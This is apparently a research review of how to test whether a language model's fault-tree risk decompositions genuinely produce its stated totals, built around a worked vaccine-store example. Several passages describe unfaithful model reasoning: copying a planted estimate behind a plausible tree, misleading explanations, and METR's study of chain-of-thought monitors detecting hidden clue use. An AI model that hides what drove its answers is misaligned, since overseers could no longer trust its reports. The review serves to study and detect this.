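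For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one from the actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list, used a language model to score how similar they were, and grouped those that meant roughly the same thing. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing one from each after shuffling, while a group of one can never contain both.

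| Forecasts | Actual overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The predicted cruxes therefore overlapped with the real ones less than the shuffled lists did. A low score means that predicted cruxes mostly resembled other predicted cruxes and real ones resembled other real ones, not that the models would have done better by naming factors at random. This happened partly because the predictions were vaguer. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap for basketball fell from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled overlap fell.

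Extracting the cruxes from one completed basketball forecast worked better, with an overlap of 18.8% compared with 25.1% when shuffled. But it still found only 28.6% of the cruxes identified by comparing all nine forecasts.

The models that predicted the cruxes were small or cheap, and for the Metaculus questions, they had not seen the search results used in the forecasts. The basketball results are easier to interpret because the model that predicted the cruxes had read all the scouting reports used in the forecasts.

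These results describe variation across runs, which is different from what produced any one estimate. If every run puts the chance of a long power cut at 0.20, the power cut is not a crux by this definition, yet halving that probability would halve the total. Runs might also disagree about the age of the transfer switch even though the switch hardly affects the total. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight cruxes by importance. Comparing 30 trees for the vaccine store would show which components make its estimate unstable, but the tester would still need to remove evidence to find out what produced the 1.6%.

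In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can name questions that matter to the outside world. Eight models each proposed one crux for each of 293 prediction-market questions, and the researchers measured how much the market price moved when the crux was resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 narrowly beat a baseline that picked the time of resolution at random. Reber and colleagues report a best score of 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for the baseline. In a market that starts at 50%, those scores are equivalent to the price moving to about 57% and 55%.

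A model could do well on this benchmark even if its tree leaves out whatever influenced its own estimate. The fall from 1.6% to 1.1% shows that the police report influenced the model, whether or not the report is relevant to the store's risk.

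## Producing estimates whose total is computed from the components

The tests so far check whether a decomposition that a model has already written produced its total. A developer can remove part of the uncertainty by having software compute the total from the components. For the vaccine store, the model would supply the tree and its probabilities, and a few lines of code would combine them.

How much this guarantees depends on four design choices:

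1. Does the model or code apply the aggregation rule? A model can slip, or write down a total that it got some other way. Code that reads the components can only return what they imply.
2. Does the model estimate the components in separate conversations? In a single conversation it sees its earlier values, and it can offset a high one with a low one.
3. Does the estimator of a component know the top question? A model that sees only a question about how often a generator fails to start has little reason to shade its answer toward some view of the store's risk.
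4. May the model override the result? If it can replace the computed 1.6% with 3%, the reader again has a total of unknown origin.

### Letting code apply the rule

Somov and colleagues repeated their edit test with a software tool doing the arithmetic instead of the model. After filling in its rubric, checklist, query or trace, the model had to pass that structure to the tool, which applied the rule. The tool's result counted as the model's answer. The researchers then edited the structure and checked whether the model passed the edited version to the tool.

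For most combinations of eight models and four tasks, the gap between matching before the edit and matching both times fell below three percentage points. Most of the exceptions were small models. On chemistry grading, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B one of 18, apparently because they struggled to copy the rubric entries into the format the tool required. Software that reads the components straight from the model's text would avoid this problem. (The size of the improvement on fact-checking is uncertain. The paper gives Qwen-3 8B a starting gap of 63 points in one place and 41 in another.)

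Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because the rule was hard to apply in text, but they think the stronger models bypassed the trace on code tracing. The experiment can't really separate these explanations, because the tool prevents both arithmetic mistakes and answers taken directly from the original problem.

Using the tool also made the answers less accurate on three of the four tasks. Average accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on table claims and from 40% to 30% on code tracing, but barely changed on chemistry grading. Falcon-3 7B judged 86% of table claims correctly without writing a query, 56% when it wrote a query and then gave its own verdict, and 20% when software ran the query. With only two possible verdicts, a score of 20% suggests that many of its queries did not run properly. A model that gives its own verdict can be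 right despite a bad query, but a verdict computed by software depends entirely on the query. Similarly, a total computed from a bad fault tree will be bad, even if the model could have guessed a better total.

### Training a model to follow its components

Sometimes the model has to write the total itself, as in an ordinary chat. Somov and colleagues tried two ways to make two models follow their structures more reliably. One was the stronger instruction to trust the structure over the original problem. The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred response followed an edited structure and the other kept the original answer.

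The table shows how often the final answer matched the structure both before and after an edit:

| Model and task | Standard prompt | Strongest instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, chemistry grading | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact-checking | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen-3 8B, table claims | 19% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 8B, code tracing | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, chemistry grading | 27% | 17% | 29% |
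| Llama-3.1 8B, fact-checking | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, table claims | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, code tracing | 22% | 25% | 34% |

Training beat the strongest instruction in seven of the eight rows, but some of the gain came from better agreement before any edit. On chemistry grading, Qwen's grade matched its own rubric 63% of the time before training and 86% afterwards. Among those initial matches, the share that still matched after an edit hardly changed, from 83% to 85%. On fact-checking, that share fell from 43% to 31%, even though the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

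The results for code tracing are more encouraging. The share of initial matches that survived an edit rose from 55% to 62% for Qwen and from 69% to 83% for Llama, although Llama's results varied a lot between training runs. A developer who trains a model this way should repeat the edit test afterwards, because higher accuracy and better agreement don't show that the answer depends more on the components.

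### Answering sub-questions in separate conversations

Even with code or this kind of training, a model can still choose its components with an answer in mind. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested a way to make this harder, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In *factored decomposition*, one call to the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call receives the sub-answers and answers the original question. For example, to decide which of two bands formed first, the model would ask for the year each band formed, answer each question in a fresh conversation, and then compare the years.

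The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with sub-questions that the model wrote and answered in a single conversation:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after someone added a mistake to the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
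| Sub-questions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate conversations lowered accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary reasoning, but it also made the answers depend more on the reasoning and less on the user's suggestion. Accuracy probably fell partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original context.

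The middle row is the most like a fault tree written in a single answer. The model's answers followed mistakes in its reasoning three times as often as with ordinary reasoning, but a wrong suggestion also did more harm. Structuring the reasoning clearly can therefore make the answer follow it without protecting the reasoning from a wrong suggestion.

Even with separate conversations, the suggestion lowered the score by 9.2 points. The model still combined the sub-answers itself and could ignore them. The study also covers only one model, now very old, and four sets of questions with definite answers.

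Other systems compute the final answer outside the language model. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Lyu and colleagues used a deterministic solver to produce the answer from a model's reasoning. BIRD, a 2025 system, builds a probability model from factors and rough probability judgments that a language model supplies. Nafar and colleagues ask a language model for the conditional probabilities in a network whose structure is already fixed, which is close to asking it to fill in the numbers on an engineer's fault tree.

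### A base probability and a set of multipliers

AuditForecast, the odds-based system from Cao and colleagues, works in three stages:

1. The agent looks for a suitable quantitative model, such as a standard distribution of stock returns, before it does most of its searching. It then finds the inputs that the model needs and runs code to compute a base probability, p₀.
2. It looks for relevant factors that the base probability leaves out. It drops those that p₀ already covers, and merges or drops those that share a cause with another factor.
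3. It gives each remaining factor a likelihood ratio, and a fixed formula combines them.

The formula is the same odds update that raised the estimate for the vaccine store from a base rate of 1% to 1.6%. The second-stage checks matter there too, because if the 1% came from stores that all had unreliable grids, doubling the odds would count the grid's unreliability twice.

Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an agent that searches, weighs the evidence in prose and then states a probability. The questions came from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and a forecasting benchmark called FutureX, and they resolved in April and May 2026. Lower Brier scores are better:

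| Model | Method | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Prose | 0.134 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4 | AuditForecast | 0.123 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Prose | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AuditForecast | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prose | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AuditForecast | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

AuditForecast won every comparison, though only barely with GPT-5.4-mini on FutureX. It also beat market prices on Polymarket with all three models, but on Kalshi only with GPT-5.4.

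The fixed formula probably accounts for only part of this improvement. When Cao and colleagues let the agent combine the factors in prose and kept the rest of the system, the Brier score on 37 events worsened from 0.076 to 0.082, a small difference on very few events. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the quantitative models. On questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.094. Still, the formula lets a reader trace the final number back to its parts.

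### Checking the multipliers afterwards

Because AuditForecast records each factor, Cao and colleagues could check the factors for mistakes. They had a language model reconstruct what happened between each of GPT-5.4's stock price forecasts and its resolution. The language model judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% had about the right size. GPT-5.4 overstated factors much more often than it understated them.

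Some of the agent's otherwise traceable forecasts also omitted factors it could have known about. Among stock forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026, only about half included a factor for the ceasefire involving Iran, although the news was driving the whole market and often appeared in the agent's search summary.

The judge in the audit knew how events turned out, so some of the directions it marked wrong may have been sensible at the time. A factor can be a good reason to raise a probability even if the event doesn't happen.

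The audit also doesn't test how the agent chose its multipliers. The same agent is given the question, computes the base probability and assigns every multiplier. If it found a market price of 5% while searching, it could pick multipliers that bring the forecast to 5%. The arithmetic would be correct, and the report would look just as traceable.

### Judging each piece of evidence alone

LEAP makes that kind of fitting harder. It uses a separate model call to judge each piece of evidence, and gives that call only the piece and the forecasting question, not the other evidence, the other calls' answers or any running total. For a question with a list of possible answers, the call labels how strongly the evidence supports each one, and software converts the labels into likelihoods. The starting probability comes from historical data if possible, and otherwise from a call given no evidence or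 from a conservative default. Software then combines the starting probability with the judgments of the evidence using Bayes' rule.

The calls also record where each piece of evidence came from. If several articles repeat one report, the software keeps only one of them.

This design makes a document's influence much easier to measure. For an ordinary forecaster, a tester has to remove the document and collect dozens of new runs. With LEAP, the software leaves out that document's likelihood and recomputes the answer, and the difference is the document's exact contribution to the calculation.

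Chen and colleagues gave LEAP and a conventional forecaster the same evidence and compared them using five models. LEAP was more accurate with every model. Its Brier score was better with three:

| Model | Brier score, all evidence in one prompt | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
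| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

LEAP uses about twice as many tokens, so Chen and colleagues also gave the conventional forecaster the same starting probability and averaged two of its answers. On a smaller set of questions, the conventional forecaster then scored 0.250 and LEAP scored 0.206 (lower is better). Without the starting probability, LEAP scored 0.281, worse than the 0.269 of the conventional forecaster with no help. Keeping duplicated reports raised LEAP's score to 0.230.

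The benchmark mixes forecasts with research questions that already have answers, so these results may not apply to rare events. Each call also includes the forecasting question, so a preconceived answer could still influence the likelihood ratios. Suppose a model associates stores like this one with high risk and inflates the likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.3 for each of five documents. This would multiply the odds by 3.7 and raise a base rate of 1% to 3.6% without supporting evidence.

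### Sub-forecasts that the final forecaster can ignore

A system can completely isolate the estimators of each component and still not compute the total from their estimates. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions without knowing the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then received the sub-forecasts and all the research and made the final forecast, with instructions to use the sub-forecasts if they were helpful but to "be careful not to anchor to them too much".

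With sub-questions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the forecasts did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. But Gemini also received the research behind the sub-forecasts, and GPT-5 did most of that research two days after the original research. The extra information could have produced the improvement even if Gemini ignored every sub-forecast.

No rule specifies how the sub-forecasts combine into the final forecast, so a response ratio can't be calculated. If a sub-forecast changed from 20% to 40%, nobody could say how far the final forecast should move. The sub-forecasts may be useful evidence, but they are not a decomposition of the final forecast.

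The systems in this section made different choices:

| System | Who combines the parts | Separate conversations for the parts | Estimators know the top question | Model can override the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored decomposition, from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* | Model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool version of the edit test, Somov and colleagues | Software | No | Yes | No |
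| AuditForecast, Cao and colleagues | Fixed formula | No | Yes | No |
| LEAP, Chen and colleagues | Software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sub-forecasts, Bosse and colleagues | Model | Yes | No | Yes |

None of them combines a fixed rule with estimators who don't know the top question. A fault tree suits that combination well because a question about one component, such as a generator, makes sense on its own.

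### What the code leaves open

If code computes the vaccine store's total, changing the generator's value from 0.10 to 0.30 will always produce a total of 3.5%. The response ratio is 1 by construction, so an edit test would only check the software. Three problems remain.

The model can still adjust its components to reach a chosen total, and access to the code may make this easier. Suppose the prompt mentions the consultant's 5%. The model runs the code and gets 1.6%, then raises two components and reruns it until it gets 5.0%. If the reader sees only the last run, the tree looks like an independent calculation. The software should therefore record every run, or accept the components only once.

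Code also can't notice a missing branch. If there is a separate 1% chance that the refrigerator breaks down and ruins the stock, the risk of losing the stock is

1 − (1 − 0.0162) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.026

The code will still report 1.6%, because nobody put the refrigerator in the tree.

Finally, separate conversations make it easier to lose the dependence between events. Suppose a quarter of long power cuts happen during severe storms, which can flood the generator and close the road:

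| Type of long power cut | Share of cuts | Backup fails | Staff do not rescue the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a severe storm | 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Other | 75% | 0.083 | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.162 | 0.50 |

A model that sees only the question "How often do staff fail to rescue the stock during a long power cut?" should answer 0.50, and the code will return 1.6%. But the two failures tend to happen in the same storms. The chance of both during a long cut is

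0.25 × 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.083 × 0.40 = 0.105

which makes the total 0.20 × 0.105, or 2.1%. The question should have asked how often staff fail when the power is out *and the backup has failed*. The right answer to that is 0.65, which also gives 2.1%. Every number in the first version was a correct answer to the question the model received, and the total was still too low.

### Building the vaccine estimate

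A procedure for the vaccine store that deals with most of these problems would be:

1. One conversation writes the tree without any probabilities. It defines each event, including how long a "long" power cut lasts, and states the conditions under which each one applies.
2. An engineer, or a model in another conversation, looks for missing causes and for events such as storms that affect several branches.
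3. For each component, about ten new conversations receive its definition, its conditions and the relevant documents. They don't see the manager's question, the other components or any estimate of the total.
4. Code takes the median answer for each component and combines them.
5. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong has to change a component or add a branch and give a reason. The software keeps both versions.

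With five components, the third step takes about 50 short conversations. It also requires someone to decide which documents matter for which component. If the police report goes only to the conversations about theft, it can't raise the estimated chance of a failed rescue. But if the report contains real evidence that the staff are careless, the rescue estimate won't reflect it.

The procedure may not give a more accurate total than asking the model directly. In Potash's comparison, the recombined answer was better less than half the time. The procedure also guarantees only the calculation that the code performs. If the model explains its 0.10 for the generator by breaking it down into batteries, starter motors and maintenance, the 0.10 may still not have come from those parts.

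The tester can check the whole procedure for leaks by planting a random total in the manager's question. The conversations that estimate components don't include that number, so it can affect their estimates only through the tree's structure, the definitions or the choice of documents. If a planted 15% leads the model to define a long power cut as two hours instead of twelve in the first conversation, the computed total will rise even though every later step worked as intended.

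## Deciding what a tested decomposition can be used for

The vaccine store's manager might use her tree to see how the risk changes when she corrects the generator's 0.10, to decide what to inspect first, or to set an insurance budget from the 1.6%.

If she audits the estimate, she checks the components one at a time and concludes that the total is as sound as they are. The audit works only if the total depends on the components. If she uses the tree to decide what to investigate, the tree only has to include causes worth investigating. If she treats the 1.6% as an unexplained forecast, she ignores the tree and judges the number by how accurate the model's earlier forecasts were.

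### What each pattern of results supports

| Components give the stated total | Forced answer differs | Total follows edits | Components shift with a planted total | Omitted influence found | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Audit the estimate |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Audit corrections from now on; the source of the original total remains uncertain |
| Yes | Either | Yes | Yes | No | Investigate the components that shifted; don't treat the total as independent support for a number in the prompt |
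| Yes | Either | Yes | No | Yes | Audit the branches that the influence doesn't affect and investigate the others |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | Treat the total as an unexplained forecast and the tree as a list of things to check |
| No | Either | Yes | No | No | Discard the stated total, compute a new one from the components and audit that |
| No | Either | No | Either | Either | Treat the total as an unexplained forecast |

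"Either" means the result doesn't change the recommended use. A "no" for edits should count only after the tester has ruled out a silent repair. A "no" in the next two columns means only that the tester found nothing in the available runs. One component can pass the tests when another doesn't, so branches of the same tree may belong in different rows.

When the manager replaces the model's stated total of 3% with the 1.6% that the components give, she is using a forecast from a different method. The accuracy of the model's past stated totals is therefore no guide to the accuracy of the new number. Potash found that the recombined answer was closer to the truth less than half the time.

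Judging an unexplained forecast by its record is hard when the risk is small. With the error rates used earlier (5% false alarms and a 90% chance of detection), distinguishing a true risk of 1.6% from one of 3.2% would take more than 900 store-years. A model's good record on more common events doesn't show that its 1.6% forecasts are right. Components are often easier to check. About 130 attempts to start a generator would distinguish a failure rate of 0.10 from one of 0.20, and eleven clinics that test their generators monthly would record that many in a year.

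### An audit of the vaccine store

All figures in this audit are invented. The manager is considering a second generator, which would cost $1,500 a year, to protect stock worth $200,000. In her prompt, she asks only about losses from power cuts and includes the log of power cuts, the generator's test record, the staff rota and the police report. Totals from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. The tester collects 38 runs per arm when removing documents and 30 per arm otherwise.

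| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Recompute the total | 28 of 30 totals match their trees; the other two have a misplaced decimal point |
| Force an answer | 3.0% without a tree, 1.6% with one |
| Replace the tree with prose that has no probabilities | 2.8% |
| Change the generator from 0.10 to 0.30 | 3.3%; the tree implies 3.5% (response ratio 0.93 ± 0.26) |
| Change the power cut from 0.20 to 0.40 | 3.1%; the tree implies 3.2% (response ratio 0.94 ± 0.28) |
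| Plant a random total of 0.5% or 5% | 1.4% or 1.8%; the failed rescue is 0.44 or 0.57, and the other components stay the same |
| Remove the police report | 1.1%; the failed rescue falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and no branch mentions the theft |

The first five results support using the decomposition for an audit. The forced answer is 0.64 higher in log-odds than the total with a tree, about three times the margin of error. The prose control suggests that a longer answer alone doesn't explain this difference. The edits show that the model uses the power-cut and generator values when it calculates. These results make it likely that the tree produced the 1.6% estimate.

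The last two results show that the value for the failed rescue depends on a random number and on a theft that the tree doesn't mention. Perhaps this is because the prompt has records for the power supply and the generator but none for how staff respond to a power cut. The manager can therefore audit the power-cut and backup branches, but she should investigate the failed rescue before she relies on the total.

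Some of her questions don't depend on the doubtful component. If a second generator fails independently of the first, the chance that neither starts falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the chance that the backup fails falls from 0.1621 to 0.0783. This cuts the risk by 52% whatever the chance of a failed rescue, because that component multiplies the risk both with and without the second generator. (The reduction would be smaller if one flood could disable both generators.)

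The money saved does depend on the chance of a failed rescue, r:

yearly saving = $200,000 × 0.20 × (0.1621 − 0.0783) × r ≈ $3,350 × r

The generator pays for itself if r is above 0.45. The model's estimate of 0.50 would justify buying it, but the 0.35 from the runs without the police report would not. So the manager arranges 20 unannounced night drills across several clinics, with the backup switched off, and staff fail to rescue the stock in 14 of them. That gives an r of 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.85. The whole interval is above 0.45, so she buys the generator. The revised risk without the generator is 2.3%, so the model's total was too low, but its tree helped her find the component to test.

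### Whether an accurate number needs a true explanation

A forecast can be useful even if its explanation is false. An insurer that covers hundreds of stores needs forecasts that match its losses, and it may never read the decompositions. Readers may also learn something about how the model will behave from an unfaithful explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model's answers. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer and the description of a similar patient who differed in one or two features. It then guessed what the first model would answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of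 the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The study used five predictors and covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every model, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%.

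These were yes-or-no questions with no arithmetic, but the method could be adapted to fault trees. An observer would see the model's estimate of 1.6% and predict its new total after the generator's record changed from one failure in ten to four in ten. An observer who also saw the tree could calculate 4.4%. The tester would compare the errors, in log-odds, of predictions made with and without the tree.

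Most of the gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations written by models from other families that had reached the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. The researchers reasonably take this difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions. But because explanations from models that had played no part in the decision still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, a large gain shows that an explanation is informative but is weaker evidence that it describes what caused the answer.

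The average also includes some bad failures. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors might have been wrong without them. In one example, a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. On moral questions like this one, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a gain of −30%.

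METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes a related argument about monitoring in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR proposes treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that models need for complex tasks, and asking whether it reveals enough to detect bad behavior. It tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics questions that were too hard for them, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, and others took several steps to work out.

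In 21,272 cases, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these cases in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. OpenAI's o3, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected clue use 99.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well with clues so simple that the models could use them without reasoning. But if models used a clue in only one answer out of 100, about four in five of the answers o3 flagged would be genuine solutions.

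These results may not carry over to a planted risk estimate. The models in METR's experiment couldn't solve the questions, so a correct answer without a real solution would look suspicious. But a model that sees a consultant's estimate of 5% can easily write a plausible tree that comes to 5%. It can also copy the number without any written reasoning, and the models in METR's experiment often failed to mention the simplest clues. METR warns against taking written reasoning at face value.

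*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* adds that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. An incomplete tree can still help the manager decide what to inspect.

The opposing argument is that correcting the explanation may not correct the estimate. If an engineer corrects the generator's value from the maintenance log and the model's total stays at 1.6%, the engineer may wrongly think the estimate now reflects the log. Computing the total in code fixes that number, but if the model later ranks 20 stores for new generators, it may still use its original view of this store's generator.

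Mayne and colleagues' experiment doesn't resolve this objection, because they changed the question and let the model start again. Changing the question is like changing the generator's record in the prompt, so an overseer also needs an edit test.

People may rely on written reasoning most where such corrections matter. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the position paper by Barez and colleagues, found that papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27) were more likely than others to treat written reasoning as a way to make models interpretable. Both samples are small.

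Which side is right depends on what the user plans to do. An insurer with 300 stores would collect 900 store-years of results in three years, so it could judge the forecasts without trusting the trees. The manager of one store can't wait for that many results, so she has to rely on the components. When she corrects them, she needs to know that the total will change accordingly.

### When a faithful tree leaves out a cause

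Faithfulness doesn't make an estimate accurate. Mayne and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. High-confidence explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for low-confidence ones. But high-confidence answers were correct 57% of the time, compared with 68% for low-confidence answers, which were rare.

A tree could pass every test in the audit and still omit a cause, such as a refrigerator breakdown. Removing documents wouldn't reveal the gap if none of them mentioned the refrigerator. Someone has to notice that the branch is missing, which people are bad at doing.

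*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this problem using trees of reasons a car might fail to start. In the main comparison, which *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes, college students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw six named causes and a branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw pruned trees with only three of those causes and the branch for other problems.

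Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and a combined 39.0% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. One pruned tree left out those three branches, so students who saw it should have attributed 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only about twice the original 7.8%. They assigned the remaining failures, roughly 31% of the total, to the battery, fuel and engine branches, which they could still see.

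A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A tree with a missing branch can therefore lower the reader's own estimate of the risk as well as the total computed from it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

The original explanation for this effect was "out of sight, out of mind", meaning that people don't think of causes they can't see. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives, ambiguity and credibility. Credibility could matter because readers may reasonably assume that the tree lists the important causes. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found a larger benefit from expertise than the study of mechanics had. People who knew more about the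 subject were less biased, but they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

An engineer who reviews the vaccine tree should therefore list possible causes before seeing it. The tester can also run the pruning experiment on the model. Suppose the model attributes 30% of losses to refrigerator faults, 10% to theft and 8% to other causes. If the tester removes the first two branches and asks again in a new conversation, the share for other causes should rise to 48%. If it rises only to 16%, the model's estimates depend heavily on which causes the tree names.

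### Applying results from small models to frontier models

Many of the edit tests, and nearly all the experiments that changed a model's activations, used open models, which are often much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Mayne and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of open and commercial models. The table shows the normalized gain from each model's explanations (B means billions of parameters).

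| Family | Normalized gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11% (0.6B), 16% (1.7B), 24% (4B), 29% (8B), 34% (14B), 36% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 18% (1B), 37% (4B), 34% (12B), 35% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 33% (nano), 34% (mini), 35% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 27% (Haiku), 34% (Sonnet), 28% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 31% (Flash), 28% (Pro) |

The smallest models did worst, but the larger open models did as well as the commercial ones, all of which now have successors. Greater reasoning effort slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations, but GPT-5.2's showed no clear trend.

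This is some reassurance that results from mid-sized open models apply to other models too. It is less reassuring for the patching experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, which used the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3, because explanations in that family were still becoming much more informative at those sizes. Also, the table measures how well explanations predict answers, and a model could do well on that while ignoring edits to its components.

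Trends within one model family can also mislead. Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this pattern holds for other models. As its title suggests, a measure of how much a model depends on its reasoning may partly reflect the model's accuracy.

Training can matter as much as size, and its effect depends on the test. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from Olmo 3 models generally became more informative during the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Olmo-3-7B less faithful when they inserted a flawed argument. Both can be true, because a model's explanations could become more informative about its answers while the model also became more likely to discard a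 bad argument without mentioning it.

The kinds of failure found in small models are therefore worth testing for in frontier models, but the rates shouldn't be assumed to be the same. A stronger model will probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it may also repair more edits and work out a small tree before writing anything. The effect of a planted total is harder to predict because the anchoring studies have conflicting results.

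Developers of commercial models often restrict access to the hidden reasoning, and reading it may not be enough. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra discusses how reasoning has become harder to monitor. The manager's tester can still use the tests that need only prompts and final answers on such a model. The tester should run them on the exact version in use and repeat them when the developer replaces it.
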